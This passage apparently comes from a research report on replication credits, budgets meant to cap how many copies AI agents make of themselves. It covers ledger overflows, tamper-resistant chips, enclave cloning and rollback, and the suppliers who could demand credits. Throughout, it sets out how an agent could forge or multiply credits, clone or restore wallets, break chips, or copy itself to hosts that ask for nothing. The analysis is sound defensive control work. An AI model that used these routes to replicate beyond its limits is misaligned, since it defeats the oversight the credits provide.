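A public ledger can also create money by mistake if its software adds up a split incorrectly. Suppose a replication ledger stores each number in 8 bits, so it counts up to 255 and then starts again at 0. Agent A has 8 credits and submits a split that uses 1 for the birth, leaves 131 with A and gives 132 to B. The true sum is 264, but the ledger calculates 264 − 256 = 8, which matches A's balance, so it accepts the split. This error, called an overflow, leaves A and B with 263 credits between them.

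Bitcoin had an overflow of this kind in August 2010. Its software counted hundred-millionths of a coin in 64-bit numbers, which turn negative above about 92.23 billion coins. A forum user called lfm, in *overflow bug SERIOUS*, reported that block 74,638 contained a transaction with two outputs just below that limit. Neither output was negative, so both passed the software's check for negative outputs. Their sum wrapped around to −0.01 coins, and the software accepted the transaction because this was less than the 0.5 coins it used up. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, the transaction created about 184 billion coins, although Bitcoin's supply is never supposed to exceed 21 million.

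Nakamoto had written that even an attacker with most of the computing power could not create coins from nothing, because honest nodes would reject the transaction. In this case, honest nodes accepted it because they were running the faulty check.

Within five hours, Nakamoto released corrected software that rejected any transaction in which a single output, or the sum of the outputs, exceeded 21 million coins. Nodes running the new version rejected block 74,638 and built a competing chain from the block before it. Nakamoto asked miners to stop until they had updated, since fewer blocks on the bad chain would make it easier to overtake. The corrected chain became the longer one at block 74,691, and nodes with the old software then adopted it. This removed the 184 billion coins and returned ordinary payments from the abandoned chain to the queue of unconfirmed transactions.

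This worked because coins exist only in the ledger. If the coins had been replication credits, removing them would not have shut down any agents already running. A lineage that doubled every two hours would have quadrupled in the five hours before the correction.

#### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

The XRP Ledger, the blockchain behind the currency XRP, had a similar flaw from 2015 until September 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Critical XRP bug*, an attacker could have used hundreds of accounts to each offer a tiny amount of a token for an enormous price, then accepted all the offers in one payment. The sellers would have received their full price, but the sum charged to the buyer would have wrapped around to a small number. The software separately checked that no transaction created XRP, but that check used the same faulty addition.

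The Block's *XRP Ledger patches decade-old bug that could have minted trillions of XRP* (2026) reports that an AI agent belonging to the security firm Veria Labs found the flaw and built a working attack. According to the firm, one transaction could have created 18 trillion XRP, 184 times the total supply. There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. The discovery is worrying for replication credits because their holder would itself be an AI agent with a reason to look for such flaws. A second check on the total is still worthwhile, but it should be written separately from the first.

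Hidden balances make counterfeiting harder to detect. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) discloses a flaw in Zcash, a currency that lets users conceal the amounts they pay. Hornby found it with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. From May 2022 until early June 2026, an attacker could have created unlimited coins inside Zcash's Orchard pool by getting a false proof accepted. Wilcox and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, but cryptography alone cannot show whether it did, because the amounts in the pool are secret. According to Blockworks' *Solana says zero-knowledge proofs were root of mid-April bug*, a missing step in checking proofs caused a comparable flaw in Solana's confidential tokens, and developers fixed it in 2025 before any users lost money.

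An issuer who wants private balances could hide how many credits each agent has but publish every birth. Anyone could then count a lineage's births and compare them with its grant. This would reveal forged credits once the births exceeded the grant, but not while the credits were unspent.

### A replication token that money can't buy

An issuer could put replication credits themselves on a public chain, as tokens that only the issuer can create and agents are not allowed to buy. Earnings and gifts of money would then no longer enlarge the budget. For the first birth in the earlier example, a transaction would use up A's output of 8, create outputs of 4 for A and 3 for B, and destroy 1 token. The chain would need a separate rule for destroying that token, because in Bitcoin the miner collects any difference between a transaction's inputs and outputs, and under the same rule miners would accumulate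 replication credits.

The transaction would also have to name the host and the child's key, so that A couldn't use one record to start copies in both Oslo and Santiago.

The main advantage of a public blockchain over a ledger run by one company is that no operator could quietly restore a spent token or change a balance. Anyone could also see how many tokens the issuer had created. A host could check a birth without storing the whole ledger. It could keep only the block headers, about 4.2 megabytes a year at Bitcoin's pace by Nakamoto's estimate, and ask for a proof that a block contains the transaction. This method is less safe than running a full node if an attacker gains most of the network's computing power.

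A replication token would still depend on trust in its developers during an emergency. Changes to the XRP Ledger's rules normally need support from more than 80% of its trusted validators, the servers that confirm its transactions, for two weeks. When the developers fixed the overflow, they skipped this vote so that attackers wouldn't have time to study the correction, and they published its source code about two weeks after the finished program. This was probably sensible, but server operators had to install a change they couldn't inspect.

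The ban on buying tokens would be hard to enforce. The chain could reject transfers outside a lineage, but an agent could sell the secret key to its account, and no transaction would reveal the sale. The buyer would risk the seller having kept a copy of the key. An agent could also take money to name a copy from another lineage as its own child. Neither method would raise the total number of births allowed across all lineages, but a rich lineage could exceed its own grant by using up a poor lineage's grant.

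The chain can record that A destroyed a token, but it cannot stop a computer from running a copy without one, so somebody would still have to demand the token before starting a copy. In EternalSeedBox that would be SporeStack, the only company its software buys servers from. If SporeStack required a token for every new server, the fleet could not grow without tokens. But Dogariu and Pouwelse point out that another company offering the same interface could replace SporeStack without any change to the servers' code, and that company might not require tokens.

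## Balances held in tamper-resistant devices

A tamper-resistant chip, like a ledger, keeps the balance where the agent cannot rewrite it. The chip works offline, whereas a host has to contact a ledger before every replication. The chip sits in the machine that runs the agent and stores the number of credits left and a secret signing key. The agent can ask the chip to spend or transfer credits, but it cannot read the key or change the balance directly. The chip rejects any request that exceeds the balance, and it deducts the credits before it signs anything.

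In the earlier example, A could spend one credit in both Oslo and Santiago because it could copy everything needed to spend the credit. If a chip holds the credit, a copy of A's files contains no credits. A can get permits from the chip to start one child in Oslo and another in Santiago, but the chip deducts one credit for each permit, and each permit names a single host.

As with a ledger, the host has to refuse any copy without a permit. It can check the permit offline if the chip also presents a certificate from the issuer confirming that the chip is genuine.

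A child needs access to a genuine chip to receive credits. On a machine without one, it can run but cannot replicate.

### An interrupted transfer

The best-documented device of this kind is Mondex, a smartcard for electronic cash that a team at the National Westminster Bank began developing in the early 1990s. The card had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory. The bank had little control over money once it was loaded onto a card. According to *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6* (Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues, 2008), criminals who broke the card could have "printed" money electronically. The team therefore aimed for the highest security certificate of the time, which required a mathematical proof about the design. Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock published a shortened version of the specification and proof in *An Electronic Purse* (2000).

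The Mondex protocol could transfer replication credits between chips, for example when A's chip has 7 credits left after B's birth and A wants to give 3 of them to B's chip.

1. The agents' software tells both chips who is paying whom, how much, and each chip's current sequence number, which goes up with every transfer. A's chip checks that it has at least 3 credits.
2. B's chip sends A's chip a request for 3 credits.
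3. A's chip checks the request against the details it stored, lowers its balance from 7 to 4 and sends a value message.
4. B's chip checks the value message, raises its balance from 0 to 3 and sends an acknowledgement.
5. A's chip receives the acknowledgement and closes the transfer.

Anyone can fake the instructions in step 1, but those instructions don't move any credits. Cryptography protects the other messages. An agent that recorded the value message could send it to B's chip again, but the chip would ignore it because it is no longer waiting for a message with those sequence numbers.

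The connection may fail after step 3, or either agent may cut it on purpose. A's chip then has 4 credits, B's has none, and 3 are missing. If A's chip took back the missing credits after a wait and the value message then arrived, this would be the mistaken refund that Zhu and Wang found in ledgers.

A Mondex card that abandons a transfer records it in an exception log if money could be missing. The paying card does this if it has sent the value but received no acknowledgement, and the receiving card does it if it has requested the value but not received it. A card never takes the money back on its own. Once both cards have ended the transfer, their logs show what happened.

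| A's chip logged it | B's chip logged it | What happened | Credits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A's chip never paid and still has 7 | 0 |
| Yes | No | B's chip received the credits, but the acknowledgement went missing | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | The credits left A's chip and never reached B's | 3 |

In the last case the issuer can safely replace the 3 credits, because B's chip will no longer accept the old value message. The issuer must not replace them more than once for each pair of sequence numbers.

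According to the Bank for International Settlements' *A handbook for offline payments with CBDC* (2023), on central bank digital currency, every offline payment has a moment when the value has left one device and not yet reached the other. The handbook calls a transfer that fails at this moment a torn transaction. The designer can only choose how the transfer fails. In Mondex, the value is lost but a record remains.

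### What the Mondex proof covers

Stepney and colleagues proved two properties of the system as a whole:

- **No value created.** The sum of all balances never increases.
- **All value accounted for.** The sum of all balances plus all recorded losses never changes.

In the interrupted transfer, the balances fall from 7 to 4 and the losses rise from 0 to 3, so both properties hold. Mondex has no births, so a chip for replication credits would need one more operation, which deducts a credit and signs a permit. The invariant would become

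credits held + credits lost in transfer + births so far = first grant

The proof compares a simple model with a detailed one. In the simple model, a transfer is a single step that succeeds, loses the money or does nothing. The detailed model has separate cards, messages that can go missing and power that can fail at any moment. The proof shows that whatever happens in the detailed model could also have happened in the simple one, where the two properties are easy to check. The proof was done by hand, took more than 200 pages and exposed a security flaw in one of the minor protocols, which the developers fixed. The KIV group's *Mondex Verification using KIV* describes a later verification that also modelled the cryptography.

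The original proof takes several things for granted:

- **Messages.** Only genuine cards can produce valid requests, value messages and acknowledgements.
- **Cards.** Every genuine card follows its program. Nobody in the model can open a card and change its balance.
- **Sequence numbers.** They never run out. Stepney and colleagues argue that the card would physically wear out first.
- **Exception logs.** They have unlimited room in the model, but a real card has space for only a few entries.
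- **Archive.** Somebody copies the logs to a store outside the card and never loses them. A card clears its log only when it receives a code calculated from the archived entries.

The log's small size matters more for agents than for shoppers, because an agent could start and abandon thousands of transfers to fill it. A chip for replication credits should therefore refuse new transfers when its log is full.

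The model also starts with a fixed set of genuine cards and leaves out how new ones join, but a growing lineage would need new chips all the time. If an agent could get the issuer to certify an ordinary program as a chip, it could give that program any balance.

The proof is therefore good evidence that chips following the protocol can't create credits, even if the agents using them lie and interrupt transfers. It doesn't cover how hard it is to get the key out of a chip.

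### The chip maker as a trusted party

Guiraud and colleagues, who work at Germany's central bank, distinguish between protecting one device and keeping a common ledger consistent. A chip can make sure that A's balance falls from 7 to 4, but it cannot give the issuer or any other chip an up-to-date view of the whole system. If someone breaks into B's chip and changes its balance from 3 to 300, the other chips still follow their rules and accept its credits, because none of them has a record of the total. Discovering the extra 297 credits requires a ledger or a later comparison of records.

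While the issuer is out of reach, everyone has to trust the chip and the company that made it instead. Guiraud and colleagues point out that it is very hard to rule out that a hidden ability to clone or restore chips was built in during design or manufacturing. In most cases, they write, the maker could in principle double-spend on an arbitrary and potentially devastating scale. So could a government that can give the maker orders, or an agent that breaks into the maker's systems. The keys used to set up the chips are another weak point. BIS warns that exposing the master keys could compromise an entire payment system.

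Chips also make it difficult to replace lost credits. Guiraud and colleagues describe a trilemma in which a payment system can have at most two of these properties:

- it works offline
- nobody can double-spend
- people who lose their device don't lose their money

Suppose A reports that its server has burned down with 4 credits on the chip. The issuer can't verify this, and it can't block a chip that stays offline. If the issuer replaces the credits and the old server is still running, A has 8. The cautious policy is not to replace them. Honest lineages would then lose credits whenever a server failed unexpectedly, although they could move their credits before a planned shutdown.

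### Whether breaking a chip pays

Defenders of tamper-resistant money don't have to claim that their chips are unbreakable. BIS recommends that an attack should ideally cost more than the attacker can gain from it, and reports that most vendors design their products with this in mind. If K is the cost of breaking a chip and V is what a forger can spend before being stopped, the attack is unprofitable when

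K > V

Suppose breaking a payment card costs $50,000, no shop accepts more than $100 offline from any one card, and the forger can visit 200 shops before the card is blacklisted. V is then $20,000, so the forger loses $30,000.

Attackers have repeatedly broken hardware that was meant to be secure. Jager cites 1999 research that recovered secret keys from smartcards, and the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks of 2018 and 2020, which compromised SGX, a protected area in Intel processors. Checkm8, from 2019, exploited a flaw in Apple devices that no software update can repair, and could affect millions of phones. In October 2025, university researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain keys that let them forge an Intel server processor's proof of what software it is running. Jager notes that current designs defend well against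 some of the older attacks, but considers it unwise to assume that hardware that seems secure today will stay secure.

The economic argument is weaker for replication than for money, even if a chip costs $50,000 to break. Once somebody has extracted the key, ordinary software can sign as many permits as hosts will accept, without a chip deducting credits. If 10,000 hosts accept one permit each, breaking the chip costs $5 per copy. Every descendant also inherits the key and can sign its own permits.

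The comparison between K and V also assumes that the attacker wants money. An agent that wants copies of itself may be willing to spend $50,000 on something with no resale value. The cost then matters only if the agent can't afford it, and Truth Terminal received that amount as a gift. Payment systems have a milder version of this problem. BIS warns that some attackers will break a system to damage its reputation or improve their own, even if they lose money.

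A money forger also has to turn the forged balance into something useful. BIS suggests limiting how much a device can pay into an online account and watching for unusual flows when money returns to the bank. A replication credit never returns to a bank because the holder uses it up when it replicates, so the issuer has no flow to watch unless hosts report each replication.

An agent on a rented server has one disadvantage compared with a human forger, which is that it can't physically handle the chip. Jager stresses that the owner of a payment card may also be the attacker, with unlimited time and physical access. Some attacks work remotely, but for the others the agent would have to pay, persuade or deceive a person.

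However, this advantage depends on the host. The chip is most useful when the host may be dishonest, but a dishonest host has physical access to it. A host that the issuer trusts could keep the agent's balance in its own software and would hardly need the chip.

### Limiting the damage from a broken chip

Jager recommends combining several defences so that a broken chip does not bring down the whole system. BIS adds that breaking one device should not affect the others or make them easier to break.

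#### Separate keys

If all chips share a key, a forger who breaks one can imitate all of them. If each chip has its own key, the issuer can revoke the broken chip's key without affecting the others. But chips of the same design have the same flaws, so breaking a second chip might cost $500 even if breaking the first cost $50,000.

Using several chip designs reduces the risk that a single flaw affects every chip, but Jager warns that it also makes the system more complex and gives attackers more places to look for flaws. This drawback is serious for replication, because an agent needs to break only the weakest design that hosts accept. If two chips from different makers had to approve each birth, the agent would have to break both, and neither maker could forge credits alone. The hardware would cost more, and the two balances would still have to match after an interruption.

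#### Limits and expiry dates

Balance limits help only if something other than the broken chip enforces them. Suppose each host accepts at most 2 births from any one chip before it contacts the issuer. With 50 isolated hosts, an extracted key can then authorise at most 100 births directly. But the forger can also use the key to send credits to honest chips, which hosts treat as separate holders. If 50 honest chips each accept 8 forged credits, that allows another 400 births. The receiving chips therefore also need to limit how many credits they accept.

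The issuer can also make each chip's certificate expire after, say, a week. A forger could renew it by posing as the chip, so the issuer should renew a certificate only after comparing the chip's log with the hosts' records of births. Honest chips would also have to contact the issuer once a week.

#### Revocation

BIS suggests sending devices a list of compromised devices to refuse. Someone has to discover the compromise first, and hosts that never receive the list will accept the compromised device until its certificate expires.

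Revocation also doesn't remove forged credits that have already reached honest chips. If B's chip has 4 genuine credits and receives 3 forged ones, it shows a balance of 7. The issuer can separate them later only if it knows where each credit came from.

#### Tracing forged credits

Some designs combine chips with the cryptographic methods described earlier for identifying double-spenders. One is PayOff, by Beer and colleagues, which is among five academic proposals for digital money that Guiraud and colleagues examine. PayOff relies on secure hardware to prevent double-spending. If the hardware fails, the central bank can recognise counterfeit money and trace the fraud to its origin, while honest users stay anonymous.

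This combination suits replication better than tracing alone because a chip, unlike a key in an agent's files, is in one particular machine, and the issuer can record who owns it. The owner may be able to explain who had access, and the issuer can hold the owner liable.

Jager's ideal is a system that stays secure as long as either the hardware or the cryptography remains unbroken. The issuer can achieve this for minting by signing every credit, so that a broken chip cannot create new ones. Preventing offline double-spending still requires secure hardware, because cryptography alone can only trace it afterwards.

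#### Provisional births

Jager also suggests treating offline payments as provisional until the recipient reconnects. A host could likewise treat births as provisional, switching a child off unless the issuer confirms it within a day. This would remove forged copies from honest hosts, but they could work for a day first. An honest child would also be switched off if its host stayed offline for more than a day, so the scheme would no longer work fully offline.

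### The objection to relying on certified chips

An issuer could require every host to use certified chips. Jager objects that a certificate shows only that a device met certain criteria, since nobody can guarantee that it will resist all present and future attacks. A chip that is good at storing keys may still be bad at enforcing payment rules, and each additional task makes it harder to protect. A replication chip would have to manage births, splits, interrupted transfers and expiry dates while resisting a holder that may be very good at finding flaws.

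The Mondex certificate had similar limits. Woodcock and colleagues write that even the highest level of certification was meant only to reduce risk, because no process can guarantee an error-free product. That level required a formal proof for the overall design but allowed less formal methods for the rest of development.

Certification can also make a flaw harder to deal with once it is discovered. Jager points out that replacing faulty hardware may be much slower and more expensive than updating software. If researchers broke a widely used replication chip, hosts could keep accepting its permits and risk starting forged copies, or reject them all and freeze the credits of every honest agent that used the chip.

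## Restored and cloned state inside trusted hardware

A holder may be able to multiply credits without breaking the chip that protects them. A payment card such as Mondex keeps its balance in its own memory, so nobody can swap in an older balance without opening the card. Many server processors instead offer enclaves, such as Intel's SGX enclaves, in which a program can run without the operating system reading or changing its data. An enclave can run a much larger program than a payment card. But it loses its memory when the program stops, so the program has to save its balance on an ordinary disk.

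The program seals the file by encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same processor can obtain. Whoever controls the operating system can't read the sealed file, but can choose which version of it the program gets back after a restart and how many instances of the program to start. On a rented server, the agent itself may control the operating system.

A wallet program, which holds credits in an enclave and signs birth permits, therefore needs three separate properties:

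- **Secrecy.** Nobody outside the enclave can read the signing key.
- **Freshness.** The balance that the program loads is the latest one.
- **Uniqueness.** Only one instance of the program is running with that balance.

Even if nobody learns the wallet's key, rollback breaks freshness, and cloning breaks uniqueness by running several instances that each have their own version of the balance.

| What fails | What the holder does | Births |
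|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Spends the balance | 8 |
| Freshness | Spends the balance, restores the file that contains 8, and repeats this m times | 8 × (m + 1) |
| Uniqueness | Starts k instances from the same file | 8 × k |
| Both | Restores the file m times in each of k instances | 8 × k × (m + 1) |

Ten restorations allow 88 births, and three clones allow 24. Every permit has a genuine signature, so an isolated host has no reason to reject it. Similarly, Van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues (2007) note in *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks* that neither encryption nor a signature can show that a file on an untrusted server is the latest version.

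### Counters that only rise

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down. The wallet raises the counter at each birth and saves the new value in a file with the new balance. After the first birth, the counter is at 1, and the latest file contains a balance of 7 and a counter value of 1. If the holder restores the older file, with a balance of 8 and a counter value of 0, the wallet rejects it because its counter value doesn't match the one in hardware.

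Like a ledger, the wallet must record a birth before it releases the permit, so it must increment the counter first. If the machine crashes after that but before the wallet saves its new file, no saved file matches the counter and the remaining credits are lost.

Hardware counters are scarce. Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, worked with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many PCs. A TPM of that generation had to store only four counters, and only one of them could rise between restarts. The researchers showed how one chip could protect billions of virtual counters stored on an ordinary disk:

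1. The machine arranges the counters as the leaves of a hash tree, in which each node is a hash of the two nodes below it. The chip stores only the top hash.
2. To raise a counter, the machine gives the chip the counter's current value and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top.
3. The chip recalculates the top hash. An out-of-date counter value produces a different hash from the stored one, so the chip rejects it.
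4. If the hashes match, the chip adds 1 to the counter and stores the new top hash.

With 2^32 counters, the path contains 32 hashes, or 640 bytes. Sarmenta and colleagues estimated that each operation would take about 1.7 seconds. That is slow for a purchase in a shop but fast enough for copying a large AI model. They couldn't test the method on a real chip because it requires a command that TPMs didn't have.

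### Keys that work a limited number of times

Virtual counters would allow count-limited objects, which are encrypted keys or files that a chip will use only while a particular counter is within a given range. An issuer could give A a key for signing birth permits that works only for counter values from 1 to 8. Each use raises the counter by 1, so a ninth attempt fails. The chip decrypts the key internally without revealing it to A.

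Sarmenta and colleagues also give a rule for passing part of the allowance to another chip. If the limit is n and the counter stands at c, the chip may create an object with a limit of k for the other chip only after raising its own counter by k, and only if c + k is at most n. There were n − c uses left before the transfer. Afterwards there are

(n − (c + k)) + k = n − c

After A's first birth, its counter c is 1. Giving 3 uses to B's chip raises c to 4, leaving A with 4 uses and B with 3, as in the earlier example. If each use lets a chip sign one birth permit, this transfer splits A's replication budget with B, although Sarmenta and colleagues were thinking of digital cash and music or films that people could lend to each other.

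To keep A from sending the key to an ordinary program, Sarmenta and colleagues suggest storing a certificate authority's public key in the object. The sending chip then refuses any recipient that the authority has not certified.

They describe another type of object that a chip can use without raising the counter, so only transfers count against the limit. This limits how many machines can hold the object at once, which would cap the number of wallets that can sign permits but not the number of births.

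### One birth with a count-limited certificate

In *Offline Count-Limited Certificates* (2008), Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues achieve a similar limit with TPMs that were already on sale. The chip needs one counter and a signing key that never leaves it. It raises the counter and signs the new value together with a short record, all in a single step that nobody can interrupt.

Suppose the counter on A's chip is at 100. The issuer signs a certificate that allows 8 births and contains the chip's public key and the number 100. A then uses the chip four times.

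| Counter | Record that A's chip signs |
|---|---|
| 101 | Birth of B in Oslo |
| 102 | Gift of 3 credits to B's chip |
| 103 | Something unrelated to the certificate |
| 104 | Birth of C in Santiago |

For the last of these, the host in Santiago sends A a random number, and A's chip includes it in record 104. Before starting C, the host must see:

- the issuer's certificate, and evidence that A's chip is genuine
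- a signed record for every counter value from 101 to 104, including the unrelated one
- its own random number in the last record, which shows that the log is up to date

The host adds two births and a gift of 3, which makes 5 of the 8 credits, and accepts without ever having been in contact with Oslo. A can't hide the birth in Oslo, because record 101 would be missing, and it can't replace that record, because the counter never returns to 101, even if the disk is restored. Two copies of A on the same machine gain nothing either, because they use the same chip and their records form a single sequence.

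The gift extends the 2008 design, which transfers a whole certificate from one holder to the next. The design's records can contain any instruction, so a gift of 3 credits should work the same way. To spend one of them, B would present A's log up to the gift, followed by the log of its own chip. The issuer can also limit the number of transfers, which here would limit the number of generations that receive credits.

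The log grows with every use of the counter, and each verifier learns how often the holder has used its chip. In the prototype, a transaction took 3 to 4 seconds of chip time plus the time to send the log. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest that holders occasionally go online to have a trusted party check the log and sign a summary that replaces the older records.

A lost record would be a bigger problem. If the machine crashes after the chip raises the counter but before the disk saves the record, the log has a permanent gap and later verifiers will reject the certificate.

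### Why counters don't rule out cloning

The certificate resists cloning because the chip itself signs each use. Enclave programs often use a counter only to check that a saved file is the latest one. If two instances load the latest file, both pass the check, because the counter doesn't track how many instances have loaded it.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposals for programs that use SGX and found 14 of them, about 20%, insecure against cloning. Ten of the 14 resist rollback but not cloning: three use monotonic counters, and seven never save their state, so there is nothing to roll back. Databases did worst, with 9 out of 14 vulnerable. Two users of a cloned database may see different contents without knowing it, just as two hosts could see different balances from a cloned wallet.

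The 72 proposals came from two public lists, and the researchers left out projects with too little documentation. They mostly judged the designs from their descriptions, so the 20% figure is not an estimate for products in use. The study did not look at replication budgets, but its explanation applies to them because the weakness comes from SGX.

SGX prevents anyone from copying the memory of a running enclave, and a file sealed on one processor won't open on another. But all instances of a program on a single processor have the same identity and sealing key, and Intel acknowledges that it offers no way to tell them apart.

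A wallet could use its counter more strictly by raising it before each birth and continuing only if the result was exactly one more than the last value it had seen. If one instance had already spent a credit, a second would get too high a number and stop. The first would also stop at its next birth, because the second had raised the counter. The remaining credits would be unusable, but none would be spent twice. Raising and reading the counter must be a single step, since two instances could otherwise both raise it and then read the same value. Briongos and colleagues report that hardware counters are no longer available to SGX programs in the cloud, so a wallet there would need another kind of counter.

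*No Forking Way* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, presented CloneBuster, which lets instances detect each other through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Each instance repeatedly fills the same part of the cache and times how long its data takes to read back. A clone pushes that data out, which slows the reading. CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99, a measure that reflects both missed clones and false alarms. It doesn't need a trusted third party, but it can't detect an instance on another machine.

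### What remote attestation leaves out

A verifier might hope to find out about clones by asking the processor. Remote attestation lets a processor prove to a distant party which program it is running:

1. The verifier and the enclave start to agree on an encryption key for their conversation.
2. A trusted component of the processor signs a hash of the program in the enclave, together with details of the machine. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
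3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the verifier can send secrets, such as a grant of credits, over the encrypted connection.

The signed report is evidence that a genuine wallet program is running on a genuine processor. In SGX, it doesn't show whether the wallet's balance is the latest or whether another instance is running at the same time. If A starts two wallets, both pass the check because both are genuine.

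*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains. Some of them use ephemeral identities, meaning that each instance generates a new key pair when it starts and never saves it. An issuer could encrypt A's grant of 8 credits to one instance's key, and a second instance could not decrypt it. If the wallet also keeps its balance only in memory, there is no old file to restore.

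A power failure, however, destroys the credits. If the wallet saves its balance to survive a restart, it again needs protection against rollback. The issuer must also remember which key received A's grant. Otherwise A could start a new instance, present that instance's key and collect another 8 credits.

### Limiting the number of running copies

*ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) limits how many instances of a program can work at once. Cloud companies want to start more instances when demand rises, without asking the program's owner each time, but extra instances can defeat a program's own limits. If a password service allows three guesses per account, an attacker with ten isolated instances gets 30, which is the same weakness a per-copy counter has.

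In ReplicaTEE, the owner gives a provisioning service the program's hash, a secret key that the program needs for its work, and a maximum number of instances. The owner can then go offline. The provisioning service, which itself runs in enclaves, handles each new instance as follows:

1. The cloud company starts the instance without the secret key.
2. The service uses remote attestation to check that the instance is running the right program.
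3. The service counts the instances already running. If there are fewer than the maximum, it sends the new one the key and an expiry time, called a lease.
4. The instance stops when the lease expires, unless the service has renewed it.

The service can't tell a stopped instance from one whose messages someone is blocking, so it counts an instance as running until its lease ends. This is safer than returning a credit after a period of silence, because the instance has the deadline and stops itself when it arrives. The instance needs a trustworthy clock to do this.

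An attacker could also clone the provisioning service, and two isolated copies could each approve the last permitted instance. ReplicaTEE therefore stores the list of instances on a separate group of 2f + 1 storage servers, which keeps the record consistent as long as no more than f are compromised. One chip's monotonic counters can't do this for a service spread over several machines, as Soriente, Karame and colleagues explain in a shorter account, *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud*.

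Limiting the number of copies thus still required a shared record, even though every program involved ran in trusted hardware. The enclaves keep the secret key from the cloud company, but the service also needs the storage servers to keep count of the copies. In tests with three storage servers, approving an instance took about 270 milliseconds, only 10 of which were spent updating the record. But the service can't approve any instances without access to the record.

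Like the AI Replication Sandbox, ReplicaTEE limits how many instances run at once but not how many start in total. The program must also keep its secret key only in memory, because all its instances on one machine share a sealing key.

### Whether a shared record is always necessary

*The Forking Way* identifies four defences among its 29 designs.

| Defence | Rollback | Cloning | Main drawback |
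|---|---|---|---|
| Save no changing data | Prevents it | Leaves programs that use random numbers exposed | The program can't keep a balance through a restart |
| Generate a new key at each start | Prevents it only if the program saves no changing data | Can prevent it | Someone may have to maintain a list of valid keys |
| Let a fixed group of clients compare what they have seen | Can prevent it | Leaves programs that use random numbers exposed | All clients must be online and trust each other |
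| Record the program's state on the blockchain | Can prevent it | Can prevent it, except in programs that use random numbers | Updates are slow, and the enclave must see the latest blocks |

Random numbers matter because a machine's owner can run a lottery program several times and publish only the best result. A wallet that subtracts credits doesn't have this problem, so recording its balance on a blockchain would be the most complete of the four defences.

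The blockchain helps only if the enclave has its current version. The machine's owner controls the enclave's network connection and can withhold new blocks. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues found such a flaw in Phala, a blockchain already in use, where an isolated second instance could answer questions with out-of-date data. They also found cloning flaws in two other working systems, Ten and the Secret Network, and reported all three to the developers. One remedy is for each answer to include the number of the latest block the enclave has received, so that the recipient can check how old the data is. This doesn't help an offline host, which can't look up the current block number.

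A single device can do without an outside record. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit for processors in cars and other equipment. Every enclave on these processors is started by the security monitor, a small layer of trusted firmware. With Keyfort, the monitor does not start a program if N instances are already running, where N is 1 unless the developer changes it. Keyfort also provides monotonic counters and includes N in its attestation reports, so a verifier learns the limit, which SGX's reports omit.

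This works because every enclave on the device has to go through the same monitor. A second device has its own monitor, which has no information about the first. Keyfort can move an enclave between devices by preparing a disabled instance on the new one, transferring the data and then switching over, so the two instances never run at the same time. In tests, the program was unavailable for about 0.7 seconds. Keyfort moves the whole state, so splitting a balance would require an additional protocol.

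Proof of Luck, a blockchain design among the 72 proposals in the SGX study, uses a cruder method to ensure that only one copy runs on a machine. It reserves all of the machine's monotonic counters when it starts, which leaves none for a clone or any other program.

Limiting copies requires a shared record only if the credits don't belong to particular devices. In ReplicaTEE, any machine in the cloud may start the next instance, so a shared record has to count instances across all of them. If A's device holds 4 credits and B's holds 3, neither needs a record of what the other has spent, as long as neither balance can be cloned or restored to an earlier state. Count-limited objects work this way. So does reserving credits for Oslo or Santiago, except that with count-limited objects the holder can transfer the credits while offline.

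The shared record can also be very small. Van Dijk and colleagues used one TPM in an otherwise untrusted server to provide virtual counters for hundreds of clients. The server's operator could refuse to answer but could not turn a counter back without the clients noticing. An issuer could use such a server as a ledger without trusting its operator to keep balances honestly, but an agent would have to contact the server before each birth.

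## Who refuses to run a copy without credit

Even if nobody can forge a replication credit or spend it twice, credits don't stop an agent from copying itself to a computer whose owner never asks for one. Suppose the lineage in the earlier example has used all 8 credits, and A then copies itself to such a computer. The ledger still balances and every signature is still valid, but there are now 10 agents instead of 9.

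Even perfectly conserved credits limit the number of copies only under four conditions:

1. Every copy needs some input, such as computing power, model weights, money or network access.
2. Every supplier of that input demands a credit.
3. Suppliers can recognise a copy.
4. The replicator cannot get the input in any other way.

Budget software can come close to this inside one company, where agents may have no other way to reach a paid service, but a replicating agent can look for suppliers anywhere on the internet.

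### What a copy needs and who supplies it

Every program needs a computer to run, so the need for an input is the easiest condition to accept. A large model needs a fairly powerful one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 data-centre chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

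Several kinds of company control something that a copy needs.

| Possible verifier | Input | How it could demand a credit | How a replicator might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Rented computers | Ask for a permit before starting an agent | Rent from another host |
| Chip maker | Processors | Build chips that stop working without a licence | Use older or weaker chips |
| AI laboratory | Its own models | Serve only agents with a credit | Switch to an open-weight model |
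| Payment firm | Money | Block payments for uncredited copies | Pay in cryptocurrency |
| Internet provider | Network access | Disconnect machines that run uncredited copies | Hide its traffic among ordinary traffic |

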